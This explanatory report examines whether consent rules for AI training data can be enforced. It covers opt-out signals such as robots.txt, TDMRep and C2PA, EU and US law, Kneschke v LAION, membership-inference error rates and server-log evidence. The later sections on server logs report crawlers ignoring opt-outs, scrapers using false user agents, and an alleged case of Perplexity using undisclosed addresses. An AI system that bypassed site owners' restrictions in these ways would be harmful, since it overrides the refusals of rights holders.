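# Could Provenance Tracing Make Consent Rules for AI Training Data Enforceable?

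## Consent for training data and what must be proved

Consent rules for AI training data are the laws, contracts and technical signals through which authors, publishers and other data holders allow or refuse the use of their work to train AI models. Most disputes concern large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict how a passage continues. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the usual size of a training set as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer, the company or institute that trains the model, seldom lets outsiders see that text.

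A refusal is therefore easier to state than to enforce. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) compares the problem with that of a manufacturer whose product photographs appear on someone else's online marketplace, where the manufacturer can see them and bring a claim. An article leaves no such visible copy in a language model. Training on it makes small changes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the model's answers may draw on the article without repeating a sentence of it. Anyone who alleges a breach has to reconstruct the article's provenance, the recorded history of where it came from, on what terms, and where it went.

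### Three forms of consent rule

An opt-out, or rights reservation, is a rights holder's statement that nobody may mine a work or train on it without permission. It matters most in the European Union, where the law otherwise permits text and data mining (automated analysis of text or data) of works that the miner can lawfully access. A newspaper can opt out by disallowing OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, with a few lines in its robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages named crawlers may fetch.

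A licence gives permission only for what its terms cover. According to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025), Amazon may train its language models on content from The New York Times, but the deal does not cover Wirecutter, the Times's product-recommendation site. Proof that Amazon had trained on "Times content" would therefore not show whether it had permission unless the proof also identified which content it used.

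A use restriction allows data to be used for some purposes but not others. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced a signal for such restrictions in 2025. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes how a site owner can refuse training without restricting search by adding the line "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" to robots.txt.

Where a breach happens depends on what the rule forbids. If the rule forbids crawling, the breach is a request to the publisher's own server, which the publisher can log. If it forbids only training, as ai-train=no does, the crawler may have been allowed to fetch the page, and the breach happens months later on the developer's machines.

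### One article, from web page to product

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article online in March 2022. The foot of the page has a copyright line and a link to the newspaper's terms, and the site's robots.txt allows all crawlers. In August 2023, the editors block AI crawlers.

By then CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, has visited. Common Crawl is a non-profit whose archive is a basic source of training data for most large language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* puts the archive at over 300 billion web pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. Common Crawl says that its crawler honours robots.txt, does not log in to websites and does not go behind paywalls. In March 2022 none of these restrictions blocked it.

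The archive holds the page in more than one format. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) explains that a WARC file can store the page along with the headers that the crawler and server exchanged. A WET file contains only the text of the page body, without the HTML code. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) notes that publishers who choose a Creative Commons licence typically mark it with an identifier in the HTML, so converting the page to WET can remove the licence. It can also remove an opt-out in a header or a metadata tag.

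A block added in August 2023 does not affect a copy made in 2022. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* that Common Crawl applies opt-outs only when it crawls a site. They took FineWeb-Edu, a training dataset derived from Common Crawl, and removed every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This reduced the dataset's tokens by 8%.

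A publisher can ask Common Crawl to delete material it already holds, but confirming the deletion is harder. The New York Times asked for this in July 2023, and in its lawsuit against OpenAI it counted at least 16 million records from its websites in the archive. That November, a Times spokesperson said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that an investigation by The Atlantic later found many Times articles still in the archive. Common Crawl rejects The Atlantic's suggestion that it lied to publishers and says it complies with removal requests made in good faith. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) describes a letter in which a trade group urged Common Crawl to honour removal requests, with CNN, NBC and USA Today among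 the 20 publishers that had opted out.

Next, a dataset builder turns the archive into clean text. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) did this for all of Common Crawl's news collection, 1.357 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026. It removed navigation, advertisements and other boilerplate, kept each article's text, title, date and source address, and added labels such as language and country. The fields do not include terms of use, so anyone who wanted them would have to follow the address back to the page, which may have changed since.

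One web-text dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, shows an example of this loss. A sample row contains an Associated Press article that ends with "Terms and conditions apply. See for details." The link between "See" and "for" is missing. The dataset as a whole carries an open licence, ODC-By, so a developer who checked only that licence would not see the agency's conditions.

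The article is probably on other sites too, since newspapers syndicate their stories and other people copy them. After Fan and colleagues removed the sites that opted out, 0.267% of the remaining documents still shared a run of 50 tokens with text from nytimes.com, compared with 0.354% before. Many of the matches they inspected by hand were republished Times content, which a filter based on web addresses misses.

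During training, the developer splits the text into tokens, packs them into chunks and feeds them to the model in shuffled order. The web address normally stays in the dataset and is not fed to the model, but Fan and colleagues mention a method called source-aware training, which attaches source information to each document so that the model can later cite that source.

Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, which can use the article in a second way. A chatbot can fetch a news story when a user asks about it, even if the model was never trained on that story. Publishers license both uses. Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year for AI content* (2026) describes a deal that covers training Meta's models and retrieving information for its users. A chatbot that quotes our article may have learned it in training or looked it up when the user asked.

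### Four facts to establish

Someone who wants to enforce a consent rule against the developer has to establish four things:

1. Somebody copied the work.
2. A valid restriction applied to it at that date.
3. The developer used the copy to train this particular model.
4. No licence or legal exception covered the use.

The legal elements vary by country. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025) summarises US law as requiring a claimant to first show ownership of a valid copyright and copying of the work's original elements. Neither element requires proof of an opt-out. The US Copyright Office finds copying at several stages, from collection and curation to training. Most commenters to the Office accepted, or did not dispute, that collection and curation involve copying in the legal sense. Whether a developer copied a particular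 article remains a question of fact.

Whether a restriction applied depends partly on dates, and robots.txt files have a public record. Since 2016 Common Crawl has published the robots.txt files that its crawler fetched, at intervals of two to three months according to PADAS Lab's *Different annual statistics of the Common Crawl robots.txt web archives*. In our example, those files would show no restriction in March 2022 and a restriction some time after August 2023. It is harder to prove that the restriction was valid. The person who runs a website often does not hold the rights to what is on it, and may not have written its robots.txt either. Lawenda examined 3.4 million reachable sites in five European countries and traced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country, to defaults that a platform or hosting company had set. A developer could argue that such a default is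 not a statement by a rights holder.

Use in training is the hardest of the four to prove from outside. The article's presence in Common Crawl shows only that a developer could have had it. The developer may have filtered it out, or used it for one model and not the next. Kyrychenko and colleagues find no standard way to audit whether a developer's filters did what its documentation describes.

Most licensing contracts are private, and the same copy may be lawful for one user and unlawful for another. EU law allows research organisations to mine works for scientific research even where the rights holder has opted out, and US developers rely on fair use, which permits some uses of protected works without permission.

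Most kinds of evidence bear on only some of these facts. A server log can prove that a crawler fetched the page, and an archived robots.txt file can prove what the site declared that month. Statistical tests on the model, secret marks that a publisher plants in its text, and passages that the model reproduces can help show whether the text was used in training, but not whether the developer held a licence. Internal records could in principle cover everything, which may be why courts rely on them. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) cites a decision that rested entirely on documents and company admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

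### Provenance, membership, attribution and memorisation

These four words are easily confused, and the article from March 2022 helps to distinguish them. Its provenance is the chain from the newspaper's page through CCBot and the dataset to the developer, with the terms attached at each step. Membership is whether the article was in the model's training data. Membership inference uses a statistical test to try to determine this from the model alone. A positive answer doesn't show how the article got into the data.

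Attribution instead starts with text the model has written and looks for the training documents that contributed to it. One way is to search for matching text. The index that Lazzaroni and colleagues built finds any string of characters in the news archive within milliseconds, and would return our article along with every syndicated copy. A match shows where else the words occur, but doesn't establish where the model got them. Another way is to estimate how much each training document influenced the model, but Fan and colleagues warn that the computationally feasible methods can be inaccurate.

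In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) roughly define a passage from the training data as memorised if the model gives it an unusually high probability compared with similar passages it never saw. Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to reproduce the passage. But for books and the model Llama 3.1 70B, they found that a 50-token passage could count as memorised at a probability as low as 10<sup>-27</sup>, far too small for repeated prompting to produce it in practice.

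A developer can train a model on our article and the model may never recite it. Cooper and colleagues state explicitly that failure to extract a text is no evidence that it was absent from the training data. Successful extraction is much stronger evidence that the text was present. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that extracting a passage shows that the model memorised it, and that a model can memorise only what it was given. However, *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) holds that proof of memorisation, a technical property, is distinct from proof of copying under copyright law.

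A model may also have been given a text in some other version. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of the passages. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments had remained in the data, and some passages, such as counting sequences, were predictable. When the researchers deleted partial matches too, the figure fell to about 1%.

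Facts spread even more easily than wording. Fan and colleagues trained one model without any articles from 1,158 news publishers and another with the articles that an opt-out had not already excluded. The models' average scores on general-knowledge tests were 42.6% and 42.8%, respectively. The first model also did no worse on questions about current affairs, which the researchers attribute to republished articles and other sources for the same facts. Both models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. But a chatbot that can tell a user what a publisher's article reported may well have learned it from another source.

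### How often a test is wrong

Membership inference gives each document a score, and the tester flags as "used" every document that scores at or above a chosen threshold. For example, suppose a developer used five of ten articles. The used articles score 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, and the unused ones score 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 6, the tester catches three of the five used articles and wrongly accuses the developer of using one of the five unused ones. The true-positive rate, the share of used documents that the test flags, is 60%. The false-positive rate, the share of unused documents that it flags, is 20%.

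Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false accusation, but the test then finds only one of the five used articles. To describe a test without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random used document scores above a random unused one. The ten articles make 25 such pairs, and the used article scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.72. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

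A test can have a respectable AUC and still detect very few documents at the strict thresholds that an accusation calls for. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tried to detect documents that a model had seen once by comparing it with a twin model that had not been trained on them, a better reference than any outsider could get. The AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 3.8% of the used documents. Out of 1,000 used and 1,000 unused documents, it would flag 38 used and 10 unused ones. Pooling many documents helps a great deal, which is why Banaei and colleagues treat whether a developer used a whole collection as a separate question from whether it used a single document.

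An error rate also holds only for the kind of unused document the tester measured it on. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a test to a 1% false-positive rate using news articles that had no near-duplicate in the training data. When they applied it to articles that were absent from the data but had a syndicated version in it, the test flagged 99.7% of them. It could reliably tell whether some version of the story had been in the training data, which may be enough for a publisher whose complaint is that a developer took the text at all. But if the complaint is that the developer ignored the opt-out on the publisher's own site, the copy could have come from a partner's site that had no opt-out.

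## Opt-out signals and their legal force

A syndicated copy can escape an opt-out because the most common opt-out signals apply to a web address. A newspaper's robots.txt file covers only the newspaper's own site, and a partner that republishes the story has its own file. Other signals are embedded in a work's file or recorded in a register of works, so they can still apply to a copy on another site. Crawlers can physically bypass all of these signals, so their force depends on the law. In the EU, a valid signal cancels a permission to copy, but no US statute gives an opt-out that effect.

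### Signals at a web address

Robots.txt dates from 1994, when the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that site owners list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, turned the convention into a specification, RFC 9309, in 2022. A newspaper's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
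User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

A crawler that follows the protocol fetches this file first and looks for its own name. GPTBot and CCBot are named in the first group, where the slash bars them from every page on the site. Every other crawler comes under the asterisk and may fetch anything outside the subscribers' folder. The editors must therefore name each crawler they want to keep out, and a new AI crawler may fetch those same pages until they add its name. RFC 9309 states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation, and a crawler that ignores them gets the page like any other visitor.

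Cloudflare's Content-Signal line states preferences by purpose, so the editors don't need to list crawlers by name. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by the think tank's Paul Keller, gives its three categories as search, ai-train and ai-input. The ai-input category would cover a chatbot that fetches a page to answer a user's question. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format supported mainly by US publishers and content delivery networks, uses robots.txt to direct crawlers to a separate licence file, which can state a price as well as a refusal. An IETF working group is drafting a shared vocabulary for such preferences. By December 2025 its draft defined only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and neither was close to consensus, according to Keller, who co-edits the draft.

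French publishers developed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) specifically to express the EU opt-out, working in a community group of the W3C, a web standards organisation. A site can send "tdm-reservation: 1" in the headers that accompany a page, put the same value in the page's HTML, or list the reserved parts of the site in a file at a fixed address. A second field can link to licence terms. The header also works for images, which have no HTML of their own. Slides from the W3C (2025) list major newspapers among the adopters. Open Future told the European Commission, in its answer to *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), that it has seen little uptake beyond news publishers close to the protocol's development. It also finds the protocol too coarse to distinguish well between kinds of mining.

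Terms of service are the least technical of these signals. A sentence such as "You may not use automated programs to copy this site" is easy for a person to understand, but it has no fixed wording or location. A crawler that follows a direct link to an image may never load the terms.

### Signals attached to the work

The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) maintains a format for putting the opt-out in the media file. The format builds on C2PA, a standard for signed records of where a photo or video came from. The creator's software adds a small block of data that marks each of four uses as allowed, not allowed or allowed on conditions: data mining, AI training, the training of generative models, and use as input to a model. A digital signature ties the block to the file, which makes tampering detectable but doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the block.

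Photographers also have an older option. IPTC metadata, the fields in which picture agencies record captions and credits, now includes one for data mining.

TDM.ai, a protocol from the company Liccium, stores the opt-out outside the file. Software computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the content, and the rights holder registers the opt-out under that code. A developer would compute the fingerprint of each item in its dataset and look it up. The opt-out survives the loss of metadata, and the rights holder doesn't need to control a website, but as of January 2026 nobody had used TDM.ai in production, according to Open Future. An earlier registry, Spawning's Do Not Train, had collected several million entries. Open Future found that it was no longer publicly accessible and apparently unmaintained, so a rights holder who had relied on it alone would have to register the opt-out elsewhere.

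### Copied works and late opt-outs

Suppose a photographer publishes a picture on a personal site whose robots.txt disallows AI crawlers, and a blogger reposts it. A crawler that reaches the blog checks the blog's robots.txt, finds no restriction and downloads the picture. TDMRep headers and terms of service on the photographer's site fail for the same reason.

An IPTC field or CAWG block survives if the blogger posts the original file, but not if the blogger posts a screenshot or the blog's software strips metadata when it shrinks the image. A registry entry would still work in both cases if the developer looked it up and the fingerprint still matched the altered picture. González Otero points out in *AI and copyright* that robots.txt also fails creators who have no website and whose work circulates by email or file-transfer services.

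If the photographer adds an opt-out a year after the crawler's first visit, a new line in robots.txt affects only later visits, like the newspaper's block of August 2023. New metadata doesn't help either, because the developer already has the old file. A registry could cover stored copies if developers checked it before each training run. Developers could also check the source address of everything they hold and apply the current robots.txt, much as Fan and colleagues did with FineWeb-Edu, but the protocol doesn't require this.

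Some image datasets contain only links, so anyone who trains on one has to download the pictures again. If a photographer has added an opt-out since the dataset was compiled, it is already in place when the new copy is made. The relevant date for such datasets is therefore that of each download, and there may be many.

The signals also differ in how easily a rights holder can later prove they were in place. Common Crawl has archived many old robots.txt files, and its WARC files may also preserve TDMRep headers. With embedded metadata, the rights holder would have to show that the copy the developer took still had the opt-out field, which usually means obtaining that copy. A public registry could date each entry, which would establish when the opt-out was made but not whether the person who made it owned the work.

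### What EU law attaches to a signal

Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, Directive 2019/790, permits anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), the permission does not apply if rights holders have expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content publicly available online.

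A valid opt-out therefore removes a defence. The developer then needs a licence or another exception, such as the one for scientific research in Article 3. Otherwise, its copying infringes copyright.

Almost every word of the condition is open to dispute. At a conference recorded in *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), the lawyer Adam Rendle asked what "expressly" means, who counts as a rights holder and what is "appropriate". The directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples of machine-readable means, which suggests that the legislators had more than robots.txt in mind. Germany's version of the rule is stricter than Article 4(3), since it makes a reservation for online works effective only if it is machine-readable.

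Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must enable them to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Because the duty isn't tied to any particular work, a provider with no working method for reading opt-outs could be in breach even if no publisher can prove that the provider used a specific work.

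The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Most large US developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to the copyright chapter commit to keep a written copyright policy, to crawl only content they can lawfully access, not to bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, and to exclude sites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers. They also promise safeguards against infringing outputs and a contact point for complaints.

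Measure 1.3 of that chapter commits signatories to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They must also comply with other machine-readable opt-out protocols, but only if a recognised standards organisation has adopted the protocol, or if it is state of the art, technically workable, widely used by rights holders and generally agreed on in an EU-level process. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and let rights holders receive automatic notice of changes, which should help publishers match names in their server logs to companies.

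The commitment in Measure 1.3 of the Code covers TDMRep only once the EU process has produced agreement, because TDMRep came out of a community group and is not a W3C standard. The W3C slides go further, citing the Code to state that AI providers cannot ignore TDMRep. Even without that agreement, a rights holder could argue that a TDMRep signal is a valid reservation under the directive, because the Code explicitly leaves people free to opt out in any appropriate manner.

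The gap is larger for data that someone else collected. The robots.txt commitment covers only crawlers that the signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. For content that third parties crawled and the signatory then used, the Code only says that copyright law continues to apply. Our newspaper article reached the developer through Common Crawl, an independent organisation. Unless Common Crawl was acting on the developer's behalf, the newspaper would have to rely on the directive and Article 53 instead of this commitment.

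### The Commission's list of protocols

Because the Code relies on what is "generally agreed", someone has to organise the agreement. On 1 December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on seven protocols other than robots.txt: TDMRep, the C2PA opt-out that CAWG now maintains, ai.txt, Do Not Train, JPEG Trust, TDM.ai and the Open Rights Data Exchange. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) gave the consultation deadline as 9 January, which the Commission later moved to 23 January. The Commission planned to hold an information session and two online workshops, then publish a final list, which it committed to reviewing at least every two years.

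In its answers, Open Future said it had no experience with two of the seven opt-out signals and that nobody appeared to be maintaining another two. TDM.ai was not yet in use, and the remaining two, TDMRep and C2PA, had limited uptake for opt-outs.

At the first workshop, on 2 June 2026, rights holders wanted recognition for signals that travel with a work. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, asked the AI Office to treat IPTC metadata as a full opt-out mechanism alongside robots.txt and TDMRep, rather than as a secondary standard for one sector. It argued that IPTC metadata has carried rights information with images for more than 20 years and is already part of how the news and photo industries work. Without that recognition, an agency that has filled in the IPTC fields for its whole archive would have to repeat its refusal in a format that fewer of its customers' systems preserve.

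Some rights holders object to opt-outs altogether. In comments to the US Copyright Office, which Rendle and colleagues recount, copyright owners pointed out that they don't control every site where their works appear. Licensees may fail to repeat the opt-out, and pirates won't. Metadata can be lost when a file moves between sites, and an opt-out made after training comes too late. The owners also considered the burden of opting out unfair in itself.

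The technology industry cites the same weakness to argue against a mandatory list of opt-out protocols. In *Copyright & AI*, an article for the policy blog of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Boniface de Champris (2026) argues that people can alter metadata, that websites routinely strip it, and that it cannot reliably show who owns a work. De Champris considers none of the seven protocols fit for purpose and singles out TDMRep and CAWG as unworkable. De Champris also argues that a mandatory list would fragment the web and raise compliance costs for European AI companies, and that the Commission should instead leave the matter to international standards bodies such as the IETF.

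The point about stripped metadata is correct, and Open Future agrees with it, but it is a stronger argument against relying on metadata alone than against reading it where it survives. If a photo still contains a refusal when a developer downloads it, the loss of refusals from other copies is little reason to ignore this one. The ownership problem is real too, but robots.txt shares it, as the platform and hosting defaults that Lawenda traced show. The IETF's vocabulary work had largely stalled by the end of 2025, so waiting for it could leave robots.txt as the only signal that signatories have clearly promised to obey. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, offers some common ground by favouring clear criteria and standardised machine-readable reservations. The disagreement is over which standards to use and who chooses them.

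De Champris also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. The Commission's list of eligible participants included associations of rights holders but had no matching category for the technology industry. However, the Commission automatically invited every developer that had signed the Code.

De Champris reports that participants disagreed widely at the June workshop and that the Commission delayed the second one. In October 2026, Creative Commons wrote in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission's separate, wider consultation on copyright, that there was still "no agreed standard". That consultation, described in The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026), closed on 3 November. For now, robots.txt is the option available to a publisher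 that wants to invoke the Code.

### A registry of fingerprints

The Commission has also been studying whether a public registry of opt-outs based on content fingerprints would be useful and technically feasible. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, a reply to a March 2026 resolution, it wrote that it was finalising the study. Creative Commons asked for an EU registry in its October submission. The Council of the EU reported that governments and other contributors had earlier disagreed significantly about an EU-wide database.

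The main attraction of an opt-out registry is that it would cover copies of a registered photo, but it is difficult to define what counts as a match. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so a registry needs a fingerprint that stays similar when someone shrinks a picture or compresses it more heavily. A looser match catches more copies but also more often blocks different pictures of the same landmark. News text has a similar problem, since two agencies' reports of the same football game may share a lot of wording. Someone also has to check claims of ownership, or a stranger could register an opt-out for a work that its author wants developers to use.

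The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, also limits the registry's legal force because it forbids countries to make copyright protection depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission says it wants to avoid circumventing this obligation and describes the registry as a complementary way to opt out. An author who never registered could then still opt out by other means, and a developer could not treat an empty search result as permission.

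### "Machine-readable" in Kneschke v LAION

Courts have had to decide what counts as an opt-out without waiting for the list. The leading case concerns the German photographer Robert Kneschke and LAION, a non-profit that built a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated press release from the Federal Court of Justice, sets out the facts. LAION took image links and descriptions from an existing US dataset, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each description matched its image. It published the links and descriptions of the pairs that passed, but not the images. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded a preview of a Kneschke photo from a stock agency whose website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

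The facts of this case were unusually easy to establish. The dispute was about whether LAION was allowed to copy the photo, and nobody had to infer from a model's behaviour that it had done so.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because the research exception covered LAION. It added, without needing to decide the point, that the agency's sentence was probably a valid opt-out under the general exception. It reasoned that ordinary text can be machine-readable because language models can interpret it.

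On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION but took the opposite view of the opt-out. The court held that software had to be able to interpret the text, not just capture it, so that an automated process would leave the work alone. Kneschke had not shown that a prohibition in natural language met this test in late 2021, so LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the research one.

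Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains how the appeal court divided the burden of proof. The party that copied the work must generally prove that there was no opt-out. If there was one, the rights holder must prove that it was machine-readable at the time of the copying. Kneschke argued that ChatGPT can read terms of service, but the court considered this irrelevant to a download in 2021. He also argued that someone could easily have programmed a suitable detection tool at the time, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The judges left open whether a developer might have to write such software itself.

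Under this test, the same opt-out can be invalid in one year and valid in another. Suppose the terms at the foot of our newspaper article, which CCBot copied in March 2022, banned automated copying, while robots.txt allowed every crawler. A court that followed Hamburg would probably find no valid opt-out, because the copy predates ChatGPT by eight months. If a crawler had copied the page in 2026, the newspaper would have a much better argument, since any developer of a large language model has software that can read the terms. González Otero objects that this reading would make compliance depend on a model's probabilistic interpretation, which nobody could verify. That objection is reasonable for ambiguous clauses but less persuasive for a sentence that simply says "no AI training".

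The appeal court was more generous about who may opt out. It held that an author can rely on a reservation that a licensee declared, even a non-exclusive licensee such as the stock agency. It did not decide whether an author can also rely on an opt-out from someone with no licence. This distinction matters for the defaults that Lawenda traced, because a platform whose users license their uploads to it might count as a licensee, while a company that only rents out server space might not.

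It is less clear how far the judgment applies to training. Bird & Bird reads it as confirming that the general exception covers training generative models. But according to the Federal Court's summary, the appeal court treated that question as irrelevant because checking a description against an image was already a form of data mining.

Other national courts have set different requirements for a valid reservation. According to Keller, an Amsterdam court required in 2024 that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, whereas in October 2025 a Danish court accepted a scraping ban in a publicly accessible web policy. Neither case was about AI training. The German Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on Kneschke's appeal on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice may take longer to settle the matter,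 because the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) in Like Company v Google treats the questions about training as hypothetical and therefore inadmissible.

### Robots.txt as a lock in US law

US law has no counterpart to Article 4(3). According to Rendle and colleagues, the Copyright Office considered an opt-out system in its 2025 draft report and found it inconsistent with the principle that using someone's work requires consent. Opting out gives a US publisher no automatic advantage in an infringement claim.

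Some publishers have also tried to enforce robots.txt under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and Mashable, sued OpenAI in 2025, arguing that the publisher's robots.txt files were such a measure and that OpenAI's crawler had circumvented them.

In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by circumventing robots.txt. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor normally has to supply information or go through a process, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. Robots.txt requires neither, because the server delivers the page whether or not the crawler has read the file. Stein compared it to a "keep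 off the grass" sign.

An older case, Healthcare Advocates v Harding (2007), went partly the other way. A federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that robots.txt could count as a technological measure in the circumstances before it, where the Internet Archive's servers enforced the file by using it to decide which old pages to withhold from the public. The claim still failed because the defendant, a law firm, had obtained the pages while the Archive's blocking system was malfunctioning, and the court held that there was no barrier to circumvent. On either court's reasoning, a publisher that wants to bring this kind of claim needs a server that refuses the request, for example with a login or paywall.

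## Server logs: do crawlers obey opt-outs?

Robots.txt doesn't stop a crawler from taking a page, but the website's server can log the request. Such a log is often the first evidence a publisher has that a crawler ignored an opt-out. Researchers have also used logs to compare crawlers and found large differences. In one experiment, Anthropic's training crawler took no pages from a site that had excluded it, while nearly every request from ByteDance's crawler was for a forbidden page.

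### What a log line records

Suppose our newspaper excludes GPTBot from its whole site and later finds these two lines in its log:

```
203.0.113.7 [09/Mar/2026:06:14:02] "GET /robots.txt" 200 214 "GPTBot"
203.0.113.7 [09/Mar/2026:06:14:03] "GET /2022/03/harbour-fire" 200 18432 "GPTBot"
```

Each line gives the visitor's network address, the time, the requested file, a status code, the size of the reply in bytes and the user agent, which is the name the visitor gives itself. Status code 200 means the server delivered the file, while 403 would mean it refused. This visitor downloaded the rules and, a second later, downloaded an article that they prohibited.

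The two lines don't yet prove that OpenAI was responsible. The user agent is text that the visitor's software sends, and anyone can write "GPTBot" there. The network address is harder to fake because the server sends the page back to it. OpenAI publishes a list of the addresses its bots use, so the newspaper can check whether this one is on it.

Such lists have gaps. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), a report from a company that sells bot monitoring, licensing and a paywall for bots, describes about 45 million requests from a visitor called only "Google". Google's documentation listed neither that name nor the addresses the requests came from. TollBit traced the addresses to Google with a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name registered for an address.

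A cryptographic signature would be better evidence. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme in development at the IETF, a bot's operator publishes a public key, and the bot signs its requests with the matching private key. The server can verify the signature, which an impostor without the private key can't produce. However, the signature identifies only the bot's operator, who may be working for someone else. PPC Land (2026) describes a Cloudflare proposal for intermediaries to name their client in a separate header.

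### False names

A scraper may call itself Googlebot because many sites give Google's search crawler more access than other bots. If it then breaks the rules, the log makes Google look responsible. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, looked for such impostors in the logs of 36 websites at their university, Duke. They noticed that a well-known bot's traffic usually comes from one network. For example, 99.76% of GPTBot's traffic came from Microsoft's network. When over 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, they treated requests made under its name from other networks as suspect.

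This test flagged 18 bots, but few of their requests. It flagged 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 requests, for example, and 381 of the 15,132 from Baiduspider, the crawler for the Chinese search engine Baidu. The real rate of impersonation may be higher, because the university's security tools had already blocked some impostors. But some of the flagged requests may be genuine, because a company can use more than one network.

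Scrapers can also hide a breach of an opt-out by using a false name. For *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026), TollBit subscribed to commercial scraping services and had them scrape its own test server. None fetched robots.txt, and all used the user agent of a current Chrome browser, so a publisher searching its log for the names of AI bots would not have found them. One sent requests from at least ten IP addresses within a second.

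Cloudflare reported in 2025 that Perplexity, an AI search company, had used undisclosed IP addresses and user agents to retrieve content from test sites that were closed to its crawlers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Compliance rates based on the names crawlers declare leave out this kind of traffic, so they probably overstate how often AI companies' scrapers obey opt-outs overall.

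### The Duke experiment

Kim and colleagues' full dataset contains about 3.9 million requests. They date the requests from 12 February to 29 March 2025 and describe the dataset as covering 40 days. They identified 130 self-declared bots. They changed the robots.txt file on one busy site to test whether bots respond to it.

The university's standard file, which closed only three minor paths, was the baseline in January. Three stricter versions followed, for two weeks each. The first specified a 30-second wait between requests, the second allowed access to only one folder, and the third closed the whole site. At the university's request, the second and third versions exempted eight bots, mostly search engine crawlers such as Googlebot.

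The compliance score for the delay version is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two versions, it is the share of requests for permitted files, including robots.txt itself.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One folder only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, which fetch pages for users | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers, which gather training data | 56% | 35% | 77% |
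| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| SEO crawlers, which collect data for marketers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Link-preview and similar fetchers | 93% | 28% | 38% |
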